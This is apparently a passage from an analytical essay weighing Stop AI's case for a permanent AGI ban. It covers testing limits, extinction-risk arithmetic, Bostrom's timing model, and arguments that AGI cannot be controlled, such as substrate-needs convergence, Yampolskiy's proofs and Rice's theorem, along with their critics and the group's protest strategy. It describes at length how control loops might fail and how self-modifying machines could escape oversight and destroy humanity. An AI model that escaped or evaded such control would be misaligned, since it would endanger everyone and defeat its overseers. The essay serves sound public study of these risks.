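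Even if the risk falls every century, the chance of surviving forever can still be zero. This would happen if the second century were half as dangerous as the first, the third a third as dangerous, the fourth a quarter, and so on, because the risks would add up without limit. The chance of having survived so far would take a very long time to approach zero, though.

| Yearly risk, starting at 0.1% | Survive 100 years | Survive 1,000 years | Survive a million years | Survive forever |
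|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 90% | 37% | Almost zero | Zero |
| Falls to ½, ⅓, ¼ … of its first level in later centuries | 90% | 75% | 38% | Zero |
| Halves at the end of each century | 90% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Halves smoothly over each century | 93% | 87% | 87% | 87% |

Three of these patterns are identical for the first 100 years. Even someone who knew the exact risk throughout that century could not tell whether humanity's chance of surviving forever was zero or 82%. Stop AI is right that a finite record cannot determine the long-run risk, but for the same reason, the lack of proof does not show that disaster is 99% likely. To support that figure, the group would need a reason to think that the risk will rise or stay level, or that it will fall too slowly.

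The risk might fall as people learned how the system worked and corrected its faults, perhaps with its help, but it might rise if the system kept modifying itself or if people came to depend on it so heavily that they could no longer switch it off. Ellen's argument that machines would evolve toward meeting their own needs implies that the danger would grow over time.

Spare copies can reduce risk quickly, but they would probably not help much against AGI. Eubanks imagines someone who stores data on drives that each have a 50% chance of failing each year. If the owner adds a drive every year and replaces any that fail, the data has a 29% chance of lasting forever. This works only if the drives fail independently. Humanity lives on one planet, and an AGI that could kill people in California could presumably kill them in Australia too.

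An 82% chance of surviving forever means an 18% chance of extinction, close to the 19% that Stop AI often quotes. That is a terrible risk and a good reason to stop companies from building an AGI now. But someone who objected to AGI because the risk was 18% would have to reconsider if it fell to one in a billion.

### No technology could meet this standard

If every technology needed proof that it would be safe forever, nobody could build anything. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An engineer might prove from a computer's circuit diagram that no program can change a certain memory cell. But in a rowhammer attack, a program rapidly rewrites the cells on either side, and the electrical disturbance changes the protected cell anyway. The proof was mathematically correct, but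 it assumed ideal transistors, which real computers don't have.

Yudkowsky and Soares think it is probably impossible, even in principle, to prove that a superintelligence will behave well in the real world. They do not ask for such a proof, and they say it would probably not be worth obtaining even if somebody could provide it. They also say they approve of society taking justified risks.

Stop AI could reply that other technologies fail on a smaller scale. After a plane crash, investigators find the cause and engineers fix it, but nobody would be left to learn from an AGI that killed everyone. This is a good reason to demand much stronger evidence from AGI developers than from aircraft makers, but it does not establish how much stronger that evidence should be.

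The answer depends heavily on whether future people count. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths, which is roughly how many people die of ordinary causes every hour. But extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later. Haggstrom recalls an older calculation in which Bostrom counted those future lives and found that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 million human lives. On that view, a one-in-a-million risk is as bad as at least 10 billion deaths. Haggstrom has said he would feel extremely uneasy if politicians took this calculation literally, and the number of future people is a guess. Still, a reasonable person who counts future lives could refuse risks that look trivial to someone else.

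One can also justify a very low limit on acceptable extinction risk without counting future people. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner who decides whether faster economic growth from AI is worth a higher risk of extinction. The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer. In the standard economic model, if it loses value quickly enough, there is a limit to how much good wealth can do, so the planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. This supports Stop AI's case for caution without requiring absolute safety, but the planner still accepts some risk.

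Stop AI could argue that extinction is infinitely bad, so even the smallest chance of it outweighs any benefit. This would justify refusing a one-in-a-billion risk, but it would also require people to build an AGI if doing so lowered the total risk of extinction by even one part in a billion. Stop AI would presumably not accept that, so it probably needs a different defence of its zero limit.

### A world without AGI is not provably safe either

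Nobody can show by experiment that humanity will survive forever without AGI. Eubanks points out that if there is any constant yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, such as a giant comet impact, the chance of surviving forever is zero whatever else people do. Nobody can show that a permanent ban would hold forever either. People who rejected every option they could not prove safe forever would have to reject building AGI, banning it and doing nothing.

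Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, similarly objects to comparing AGI with a risk-free world. He argues that building superintelligence and not building it are both dangerous. Without superintelligence, 170,000 people die every day, and new technologies other than AI will probably make extinction more likely. A superintelligence that turned out well could help people avoid wars and stop new bioweapons.

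Suppose that dangers other than AGI have a 0.1% chance of wiping out humanity each year, and that building an AGI has a one-time 10% chance of killing everyone but cuts the other dangers by nine-tenths if it goes well. For about the first 117 years, humanity is more likely to survive without the AGI. After 1,000 years, it has an 81% chance of having survived with the AGI and only a 37% chance without it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, weighs such risks and finds that accepting a few percent of AI risk could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, though it calls any such estimate very speculative.

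Stop AI can reasonably reply that the natural danger seems far lower than 0.1% a year. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years. By the same reasoning as for a clean test record, the natural extinction risk is unlikely to be above about 1 in 100,000 a year. (The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because nobody would be here to count the years if humanity had died out.) If other dangers carry a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, the AGI in the example would take nearly 12,000 years to improve humanity's odds, which leaves a lot of time to look for something safer.

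But this record is little help in estimating the risk from nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, which have existed for less than a century. The total risk without AGI may be much higher than the natural risk, and nobody knows by how much. Stop AI can therefore make a decent case that the world is safer without AGI today, but that case depends on comparing the risks. Stop AI would then have to accept that the answer could change, for example if AGI became much safer or other technologies much more dangerous.

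### The benefits that "never" would give up

Bostrom's paper also uses a simple model to estimate how a permanent ban would affect the life expectancy of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise average life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If launching a superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

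A model that counts only years of life leaves out a great deal, and it does not show that a 96% risk of extinction would be acceptable. Bostrom then allows for people who would not gamble a normal life on a very long one. Adding a moderate degree of caution, taken from health economics, to the simple model lowers the limit only from 97% to about 93%. He also considers waiting while researchers make AI safer and finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, though it can be longer if the starting risk is very high.

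Haggstrom finds this reckless. He points out that Bostrom considers only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number who might live in the future. Bostrom says he has left future generations for later work, but Haggstrom thinks this is a poor excuse when policymakers might act on the paper now. He also doubts that most people want what the model assumes. He expects that most would think it mad to be asked what risk of everybody dying in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and that they would not accept even 1%.

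Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who does use that comparison, told the news agency AFP in February 2026 that governments were letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", as Morgan reports. Russell's comparison reflects the lack of consent, which Bostrom's leaves out. A surgeon needs the patient's consent, even for an operation that would probably lengthen the patient's life, but AI companies have not asked for anyone's consent. People usually think it is worse to impose a deadly risk on someone than to leave them facing a natural one, such as heart disease.

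A supporter of AGI might rightly answer that a ban also imposes on people. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick have more reason than others to want superintelligence soon, and a ban would stop anyone from building what might save them. But people can have a right to stop a rescue that endangers others, just as the police may stop a driver who is speeding through a crowd to get a patient to hospital. This makes the ban easier to defend than it would seem from Bostrom's life expectancy figures.

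Stop AI's appeal to consent does not justify a permanent ban either, because people might one day consent. Haggstrom writes that requiring the consent of everyone on Earth would amount to a blanket prohibition, which "even I might say is a bit much". He would ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Future generations have consented to neither extinction nor a permanent ban, and they may know much more about AI than anyone does now.

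Some philosophers would count a successful permanent ban as a catastrophe in itself. Bostrom has long classed "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never develops its full technological potential, as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction. H.F., a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked why people could not simply accept a future like this, in which humans remain the most intelligent species for over 10,000 years, nobody builds an AGI or greatly extends human life, and everyone dies within about a century of being born. H.F. had discussed this future with effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) and reported that most of them thought it was undesirable or best avoided. In January 2024 H.F. added a note that permanently stalling technology no longer seemed realistic.

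It is odd to equate a future like that with extinction. It would contain hundreds of billions of lives, many of them presumably happy, and people have long found their lives worth living without AGI. Under a ban on AGI alone, doctors could also keep finding cures, and people might still learn to slow ageing. Bostrom himself calculates that if medicine cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for AGI would add no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now. This reply is harder for Stop AI to make, because its lower compute cap would rule out most of the specialised AI that medical researchers rely on.

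Stop AI could also argue that building a deadly AGI can't be undone, while people who wait can still build AGI later. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, reasons this way in his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, where he says he would rather slow down and find the cure for cancer "a bit later" than risk everyone dying. This is a strong argument for waiting, but waiting is attractive largely because it keeps both options open. A permanent ban is meant to remove the option of building AGI later, so any cure that only an AGI could find would never come.

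### Why others who accept the premise do not say "never"

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Stop AI that nobody can prove a superintelligence will stay safe, but they want a ban for different reasons, so they want theirs to end one day.

Yudkowsky and Soares object to a huge risk, not a small one that nobody can quite rule out. Developers train an AI until it behaves as they want, rather than designing its goals directly. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to produce a superintelligence with drives only loosely related to what its makers intended, and they think it would kill everyone by default. They compare their call to stop to telling a driver to pull over because the car is heading for a cliff, not because the seatbelts are faulty.

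An argument like this depends on what people currently know. If researchers understood how to give a superintelligence the right goals, danger would no longer be the default, and the case for the ban would weaken. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies blames the way scientists work today, which relies too much on trial and error for a problem where the first serious error could leave no chance to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that the smarter researchers in their plan would make far fewer mistakes. They imagine, for example, people so clever that they would never predict an engineering project would finish on time and within budget unless it really would. Such people still could not prove that a superintelligence was safe, but they might understand it well enough to justify the risk of building one.

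Bengio also wants very strong evidence before anyone builds an AGI, and says that the probability of extinction should be "infinitesimal". He supports the precautionary principle, the idea that people should not take a potentially catastrophic risk just because nobody has proved that the catastrophe will happen. But he thinks scientists might learn how to control a superintelligence, and he wants a massive effort to do so. Someone as cautious as Bengio could therefore support a ban for now and fund the research that might end it.

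PauseAI's proposed ban could also turn out to be permanent. PauseAI wants to ban more powerful general-purpose AI until people know how to build "provably safe AI" and have it under democratic control. If this means a proof about how an AI will behave in the real world, and Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no such proof is possible, nobody could ever meet the condition. PauseAI could avoid this by accepting something weaker, such as strong evidence that the risk was below an agreed limit.

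Weaker evidence can still be useful. In one version of Bostrom's model, researchers start with no idea whether an AGI's risk of killing everyone is 1%, 99% or something in between. They run tests, and a system's chance of failing each one equals its risk, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. These tests cannot reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but they can usually pick out the most dangerous systems. Researchers who wait longer after a failure do better than those who fix a launch date in advance. Bostrom assumes here that people can build and study an AGI before releasing it. Stop AI would reject this assumption, since it says in its proposal that "there is no turning off a superintelligence".

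Even in Bostrom's model, it is best never to launch a superintelligence if the starting risk is extremely high and safety research does almost nothing to reduce it. Stop AI's members tend to believe both, which helps explain the belief test for the group's proposed federal agency. If they are right about control, no AGI could meet even a fairly generous limit on risk, so they do not need to insist on absolute safety. Otherwise, the fact that experiments end after a finite time is a reason to be very careful, but not to ban AGI forever.

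## Has anyone shown that AGI cannot be controlled?

Nobody has shown that AGI cannot be controlled, although several people claim to have done so. If they were right, that could justify a permanent ban, because there would be no point in waiting for a way to make AGI safe. Stop AI would also have a good reason to want an agency whose members all think the control problem is impossible to solve. The limits of testing could not justify a permanent ban, because even if people cannot prove that an AGI is safe, they might still build a safe one and gather enough evidence to accept the remaining risk.

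In 2023, the year before Stop AI existed, Remmelt Ellen published *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?*, an essay that separates two versions of the claim. The first, which he calls uncontainability, is that nobody can guarantee that AGI's long-term risk of killing everyone stays below a reasonable limit. The second, convergence, is that this risk approaches certainty over time whatever anyone does. Ellen credits the technical argument to his mentor Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher.

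### Machines that look after themselves

Ellen defines AGI unusually, as machinery that learns and can maintain and replace all its own parts without people. A fully automated economy would qualify, but a chatbot that depended on human engineers would not, however capable it was.

The parts of such a system wear out, so it has to make new ones, and it keeps learning new code. Each change slightly alters how the parts affect their surroundings. Parts whose effects lead to their being copied more often become more common, as in the argument Ellen later made for Stop AI. Ellen and Landry call the result "substrate-needs convergence". A substrate is the material something runs on, and machines need different conditions from people. Melting silicon for chips takes over 1,400 °C, whereas human bodies need to stay near room temperature. The machines change the planet to meet their own needs, which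 eventually makes it unsuitable for people.

The designers would presumably try to prevent this by building in a control system. Ellen describes control as a loop: the system detects what is happening, models it, simulates what will happen next, compares that with what people want, and corrects any difference. He argues that every stage has limits, because sensors miss things, models leave things out, and small disturbances can grow before a correction arrives. He therefore expects some harmful effects to escape control and build up. The essay gives reasons for this but, as Ellen writes, "No formal reasoning is included".

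Will Petillo set out the argument in nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), which Ellen helped edit. Petillo tried only to show that the argument was plausible and took no position on whether it was true.

| Step | Support that Petillo gives |
|---|---|
| 1. No system can fully sense, model or control its surroundings | Argued from the limits of sensors and simulations |
| 2. Machines that modify themselves have effects they cannot foresee | Argued together with step 1 |
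| 3. Some parts end up pursuing growth more than the system intended | Argued, partly by analogy with cancer |
| 4. Evolution favours those parts | Assumed as uncontroversial once step 3 holds |
| 5. Preserving the original goals takes more control than any system could have | Illustrated, but not proved |
| 6. Parts that serve their own needs gradually replace the others | Argued together with step 3 |
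| 7. Machines and living things need incompatible conditions | Assumed as uncontroversial, with chip-making as an example |
| 8. Machines have a competitive advantage over living things | Assumed to be plausible |
| 9. The machines eventually destroy all biological life | Concluded from the other steps |

Step 7 is open to question. People in chip factories already work safely near equipment that would kill them if they climbed inside. One reader of Ellen's essay also pointed out that machines could use the rest of the solar system, or live in some kind of symbiosis with biological life. Ellen accepts that machines could contain heat and pressure, but he expects them to need countless other conditions that nobody would think to contain.

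### Can control keep up?

Petillo and several of his readers agreed that step 5 was the crux. Petillo wrote, "Proving this assertion is beyond the scope of this post." When a reader asked for a link to the proof, a defender replied that people would first need to spend a lot of time understanding the argument's premises.

Petillo instead illustrates the step with two physical systems. The molecules in a gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so a physicist can predict the pressure. When three bodies orbit one another, tiny errors in measuring their positions grow until any forecast of their paths is useless. If the world is more like the three-body system, even a superintelligence could not foresee the effects of its actions.

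But people often control things they cannot predict. Someone can balance a broom on one hand without knowing which way it will tip next. An error that doubles every second would grow about a billionfold in half a minute, but if a controller removed three-quarters of it after each doubling, it would halve every second instead. So control can work in a chaotic world as long as corrections outpace the growth of errors.

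Petillo describes the problem in similar terms in a comment collected in *All of WillPetillo's Comments + Replies*. He uses the formula *y* = *x*ᵃ − *x*ᵇ, where *x* is the AI's capability and *y* is its effect on the world. The exponent *a* describes how quickly the control system's power grows with capability, and *b* describes how quickly the amount it has to control grows. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 1.9, an AI with a capability of 10 has a good effect (100 − 79 = 21), and more capability makes it better. Swapping the exponents makes the effect −21, and more capability then makes it worse. Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for an AGI, and step 5 requires *b* to be larger than *a* for every possible design.

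Ellen's good reply to the broom example is that a controller can correct only the errors it detects. If it removes every harmful variant it detects, the ones it misses have less competition and can spread, much as resistant bacteria do after antibiotics kill the rest. This is a real danger, but a change big enough to make Earth uninhabitable would be unlikely to go undetected the whole time, so the argument also has to show that the machines would always detect it too late.

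Better copying might stop harmful variants from spreading. Evolution requires changes to pass from one copy to the next, and computers can compare a copy with the original before running it. A standard 256-bit checksum would miss about one random change in 10⁷⁷. One defender of the argument accepted that machines can correct errors in stored data very reliably, and that backups work well in aircraft, whose code stays fixed. But an AGI would keep learning, so much of its code would have no fixed original to compare against. Designers could perhaps keep the goals fixed while everything else changed, but nobody knows whether those goals would still control the rest of the system.

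Dividing power among several AIs could help too, as a reader of *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* suggested to Ellen. Suppose ten AIs each have a 1% chance of going wrong in a given year, and any six could overpower the rest. If they failed independently, the chance of six or more failing in the same year would be about one in 5 billion. But if even one failure in a hundred came from a flaw they all shared, the yearly risk would be about one in 10,000. Ellen and Landry argue that machines do share such a flaw, because they all need conditions that people do not. The calculation shows that the risk depends heavily on whether the AIs would drift in the same direction, but it does not refute Ellen and Landry.

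The argument may also be too broad. *Designing for perpetual control* compares keeping an AGI safe over the very long term with controlling a machine that never stops learning. One reader replied that humanity is also such a machine, so the same logic would apply to it. Petillo answers that people depend on the living world and suffer when they damage it, which gives them a reason to stop. Machines would have no such reason unless their designers gave them one that lasted.

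### How soon, and for which machines?

Even if all nine steps were right, it would matter how long they took. If the process took a million years, people might have time to notice it and switch the machines off, or to decide that the benefits were worth it. Ellen writes that the relevant period is "decades to centuries", and reports Landry's estimate that machines would cause extinction across the ecosystem in under 500 years. He lists reasons machines would evolve faster than living things did, such as quicker reproduction and easier copying of code, but he does not derive the estimate from them.

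The argument also covers fewer systems than Stop AI wants to ban. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of essays on the theory, limits the argument to AI that can form a fully self-sufficient machine ecosystem. An AGI by Stop AI's definition could still depend on people to run power stations and make chips. The group could reply that companies would soon automate those jobs too. But a law that kept people in essential parts of the supply chain would address this danger, and might still allow an AGI that could not keep running without them. Both that law and a permanent ban would be hard to enforce for centuries.

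### Yampolskiy's case

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. He has argued that advanced AI is unexplainable, unpredictable and uncontrollable. He uses "unexplainable" to mean that nobody can explain some of its decisions in a way that is both completely accurate and simple enough for people to understand.

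*Unpredictability of AI* (2019) argues that people cannot consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its goals. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue, for instance, did not know which moves it would make. If they had, they could have played as well as it did.

But a system can be safe even if nobody can predict its every action. The developers of a chess program can make sure that it never plays an illegal move, even if they do not know which legal move it will choose, because the rules of chess are short and exact. Nobody has written an equally exact rule against harming people, so the problem is much harder for an AGI, but the developers' inability to predict its next move does not make the problem impossible.

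Yampolskiy presents his broadest argument in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He reasons that if controlling AI requires solving a smaller problem that has no solution, nobody can control AI. He then quotes impossibility results from many fields, and admits that he is "forced to cherry-pick quotes" because he cannot reproduce whole papers. Ellen refers readers to this list of results when he defends the 99% figure.

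The reasoning is valid, but it applies only if control requires a full solution to one of those smaller problems. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey that Yampolskiy co-wrote, gives as a famous impossibility result Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting system can combine people's rankings in a way that meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Countries still hold elections because an imperfect voting system can be good enough.

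Yampolskiy's proof about explicit control has the same weakness. He imagines somebody ordering an AI to disobey. If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has obeyed, so no AI can follow every possible order. According to the survey, the proof applies to any sufficiently complex agent, including a human. An employee cannot follow that order either, but this does not make employees uncontrollable in any way that would worry an employer. One reply to his paper, in the online discussion *Is AI alignment impossible*, makes the general point that people could still build AI that makes the future much better, even if the kinds of control he describes are impossible.

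### What the theorems prove

Many of these arguments rely on two theorems from computer science. Alan Turing proved the first in 1936. It shows that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to work out whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a checker could always give the right answer. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on itself, then runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker would be wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

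Henry Rice extended this in 1953. Rice's theorem shows that, for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Adding a harmful action to the end of any harmless program creates a program that does harm only if the original finishes, so a perfect checker for harm would also solve the halting problem. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives a more ordinary example: no method can decide, for every program, whether a customer-service agent will stay within its refund limit.

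But a company does not need to check every possible program. It can write one in which every refund has to pass through a few lines of code that reject anything over the limit. An inspector can verify those lines without understanding the rest. A checker can also return "don't know", and a regulator could ban any program that gets this result. This would exclude some safe programs, but the checker would never approve a dangerous one.

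Engineers already prove that some important software meets its specification. In 2009, researchers in Australia did this for seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of code and was designed with the proof in mind. Rice's theorem did not prevent them from doing so. Their proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly, so it did not guarantee how the system would behave in the physical world.

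Developers train today's AI models, by contrast, instead of writing them line by line, and the largest have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Nobody knows how to check such a model for the intention to deceive people, or even how to define that intention mathematically. This is a serious reason to doubt that anyone will control an AGI soon. But it comes from what people do not yet understand, not from Rice's theorem, which would be just as true if they understood these models perfectly.

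### The newer proofs

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, tries to close some of these gaps. One objection to using Rice's theorem is that real computers have limited memory, so someone could in principle check everything a given computer might do. Melo and colleagues made a similar argument in 2025 for AIs designed to always halt.

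Gumbau Mezquita replies with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no general method can verify a safety rule across finite systems of every size. He accepts that somebody could verify one fixed system at one moment, but the work might take impossibly long. A computer with 300 bits of memory has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms, so nobody could check them one by one. This is again a worst-case difficulty, and a well-designed system may allow a quicker check.

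His main addition is a proof that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a self-modifying AI that is safe today will still be safe after its next modification. He does not think a second AGI could solve the problem by supervising the first, because somebody would then have to verify the supervisor. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour, and so is no longer general, can be permanently certified as safe.

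This conclusion depends on what counts as general. Gumbau Mezquita requires an AGI to be capable of open-ended self-modification. Stop AI's definition only requires it to be smarter than any one person, and nobody has shown that this takes unrestricted self-modification. An AGI could be built to accept only changes that are proven safe. Gumbau Mezquita thinks this method sacrifices generality, which is fair, since the AGI would have to reject some useful changes. But his theorem does not show how much ability the AGI would lose, and it might still be far more capable than people.

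A system can be safe even if nobody can verify it. Gumbau Mezquita himself says that in any formal framework rich enough to describe an AGI, some true statements about its safety may have no proof. His theorems therefore support the weaker claim that people cannot always prove an AGI safe. They do not show that an AGI will become dangerous, which is what Ellen and Landry's argument is meant to show.

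Two papers from 2025 also report impossibility results. *The Alignment Trap* sets out five barriers, including the difficulty of finding a safe system and of checking it. One of its theorems rules out a universal alignment technique, but different techniques could still work on different systems. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* proves that no checker can verify every truth. It adds that this limits AI much as it limits people, and that an AGI could still prove things nobody knows today.

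### The 99% claim and its critics

Stop AI publicly committed itself to the stronger claim with its 99% figure in October 2024. Ellen defended the figure in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, arguing that failures would build up "at some unknown rate" and, over a long enough period, push the risk above 99%. He then used the argument about machines' needs to explain why control would not prevent this.

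How soon a yearly risk adds up to 99% depends on its size and on whether it falls over time. A constant risk of 0.1% a year would take about 4,600 years, and a falling risk might never get there. Ellen's argument about machines' needs is meant to rule out a falling risk, so the 99% figure is no better supported than step 5.

The first reader to reply admired the protesters but wanted Stop AI to drop the number, because allies in PauseAI would have to disown it. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, was much harsher. He wrote on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, that the community regarded Ellen's core arguments as "crankery". He objected to claims of a proof without formal mathematics and to the use of famous theorems to lend them weight. He also quoted Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, as concluding that "the entire scientific community would probably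 consider this writing to be crankery".

Christiano did write those words, but about an essay by Landry, and with more qualifications than Kwa's quotation suggests. He said that he had read only a little of Landry's work, that the scientific community might have a blind spot, and that he would very much like to see a clearer explanation and a real impossibility proof. But he found no mathematics in the essay and thought that it used the theorems as allegories at best. He added that the long-term effects of an AI are hard to foresee, but so are those of having a child, and people find acceptable ways to do that. Ellen answered that a child, unlike a machine, needs the same conditions to live as everyone else.

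Ellen told Kwa that he had never claimed to have a mathematical proof. He said that Landry had reasoned in his own formal notation, and that he and Landry now avoided the word "proof" because it misled people. He complained that Christiano had misread one statement of the conclusion and dismissed the whole project. He also said that Anders Sandberg, an existential risk researcher, was helping Landry turn part of the argument into a mathematical model. Kwa did not expect Sandberg and Landry's work to be crankery, but he guessed that it would prove something like Rice's theorem, with assumptions too strong to reveal much about real AI.

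Kwa also raised a technical objection. Chip factories are complicated and things go wrong in them all the time, he wrote, but the failures do not accumulate until everyone there is dead, because people and machines notice errors and fix them. Ellen replied that factories are safe partly because they need living workers and a functioning human economy. A factory that killed too many people would have to close, but an AGI that ran everything itself could carry on. Ellen's reply identifies one safeguard that would disappear, but it does not show that every other safeguard would fail.

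Landry's style is a poor reason to reject the argument, and Ellen is right that experts can take a long time to accept unfamiliar ideas. But people who claim that something is impossible have to show it, and their readers cannot check a proof they have not seen. Yampolskiy often points out, correctly, that nobody has proved the control problem solvable either. That should worry AI companies, but it leaves the question open. Even Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he was not claiming control was impossible in principle.

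Ellen has asked sceptics what they would do about the remaining chance that he and Landry are right. In his 2023 essay, he suggested that funders who had spent tens of millions of dollars trying to control AI should spend a few million finding out whether control is possible. This seems reasonable even to someone who thinks the argument is probably wrong, because a sound impossibility proof would be among the most important results in the field. It would also make little sense to fund that research and then ignore a finding that control is possible.

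## How does Stop AI hope to win, and why does it break the law?

Stop AI hopes to get 3.5% of Americans, about 12 million people, to protest peacefully against AGI. It breaks the law mainly to attract their attention. In its proposal, Stop AI says it will spread the word through traditional protests and civil disobedience until its crowds reach that size, at which point "we can stop AI development".

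Stop AI also writes in the proposal that a small group could stop AGI much sooner, and "very easily", by repeatedly barricading the entrances to AI companies' offices and data centres. This is hard to believe, because engineers can work from home, the largest models train in data centres far from San Francisco, and police can clear a doorway within hours. Ellen, who helped organise the first blockades, thought that a few people could only make trouble for OpenAI and draw attention to its recklessness, but that many other communities would then have to restrict the data, labour and hardware that AI companies need.

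### Where the 3.5% comes from

The 3.5% figure comes from research on how people overthrow governments. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Each had tried to topple a government, drive out an occupying power or win independence for a territory. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at its peak. Stop AI uses the research both to set its target and to argue against violence.

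Chenoweth has since warned activists not to rely too much on the number. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) describes it as a tendency rather than a law. An uprising in Bahrain from 2011 to 2014 drew over 6% of the population at its peak and still failed. Most of the mass nonviolent movements that succeeded never reached 3.5%. Chenoweth thinks other factors, such as whether a movement can sustain itself, probably matter as much as crowd size.

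Large crowds may also be more a sign of support than a cause of victory. The Commons Library, a collection of resources for activists, quotes Chenoweth as saying that the people in the streets are usually "the tip of the iceberg", with many more supporters at home. If movements win because of that wider support, 12 million protesters would help Stop AI much less without it. Stop AI cites polls as proof of that support, but Ellen wrote in 2024 that answering a poll takes little commitment, and that he expected most Americans not to feel strongly about the issue yet.

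The researcher Alexei Anisin argues that the data leave out failed nonviolent uprisings and successful violent revolutions, and count some movements as nonviolent even though sticks, stones and burning cars helped them win. Chenoweth and a colleague have since expanded the data and corrected some errors, according to the encyclopedia article *3.5% rule*. Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth calculated in 2020 that fewer than 34% of those since 2010 had worked, compared with 8% of violent ones.

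Even if the rule always held, Stop AI would be very far from the threshold. About 300 people joined a march through London in February 2026, which *One year of PauseAI UK* calls the largest protest ever solely about the risks of AI. Half of them came from a group more concerned with the harms AI already causes. Organisers of the "No Kings" protests against President Trump in October 2025 estimated a turnout of nearly 7 million. That was one of the largest in American history, but only about 2% of the population.

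Forty people signed up for one of Stop AI's protests in the first half of 2025. Growing from 40 to 12 million would take about 18 doublings, so turnout would have to double every 40 days to get there within two years. In November 2026, over 100 people came to a protest in which Stop AI took part, a little more than one doubling in about a year and a half.

### Toppling a government and banning a technology

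Stop AI justifies its use of this research by arguing that the American government is tyrannical because it refuses to protect people from AI, though it adds that it would prefer friendly relations with officials. But what one calls the government matters less than how a ban on a technology differs from the goals in Chenoweth and Stephan's data.

A ruler needs soldiers, civil servants and ordinary workers to obey, and a huge crowd is likely to include some of them or their relatives. An AI company, which needs a few thousand willing employees and a supply of chips, could keep training models while 12 million strangers marched. The marchers would have to act through politicians, customers or the company's own staff. This might be easier in a democracy than under a dictator, since 12 million voters could decide a close election. A ban might therefore take fewer people than a revolution, but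 Stop AI cannot work out how many from the 3.5% figure.

A permanent ban also has to survive every later election, whereas protesters can bring down a government in a day. Chenoweth's threshold refers to a movement's participation at its peak, which no movement sustains for generations.

Protests against genetically modified crops are a closer comparison. *Go Mobilize*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that they drew far more media coverage than their numbers would suggest, as AI protests have. Certain events then shifted public opinion quickly, and the essay describes those events as crucial to Europe's move toward stricter rules. The protesters opposed an industry that probably spent more on lobbying than AI companies did when the essay appeared. The essay's main concern was that AI protesters lacked political allies, which is less true now that Sanders has proposed a ban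 on superintelligence.

This example is better evidence that small, visible protests can work than that a ban can be permanent. The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops for about five years, but resumed in 2004 even though the ban was popular. Many European countries still forbid farmers to grow these crops, so the campaign did have a lasting effect.

### Did Just Stop Oil win its first demand?

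Stop AI's other precedent, which involved far fewer people, is Just Stop Oil, a British climate group known for blocking roads. The group demanded that the government issue no new oil and gas licences. Stop AI wrote that the group "just won" this demand in Parliament with "way less than 1%" of the population, and concluded that roadblocks and barricades work.

Just Stop Oil's demand did become government policy. The group began its protests in 2022, under a Conservative government that ignored them and in 2023 promised more than a hundred new oil and gas licences. Labour said the same year that it would issue none, and it won the general election in July 2024. The policy changed through an election, and Parliament had not yet passed a law.

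It is much harder to show that the blockades caused this. The International Energy Agency said in 2021, before Just Stop Oil existed, that a path to net zero emissions left no need for new oil and gas fields. Larger environmental groups had opposed new licences for years. Labour's leader, Keir Starmer, condemned Just Stop Oil's tactics, and polls found that most of the public disliked the group. Its protests may still have kept the issue in the news while Labour was deciding what to promise. The case shows that a cause can win despite unpopular blockades, which is weaker than Stop AI's claim that the blockades caused the win.

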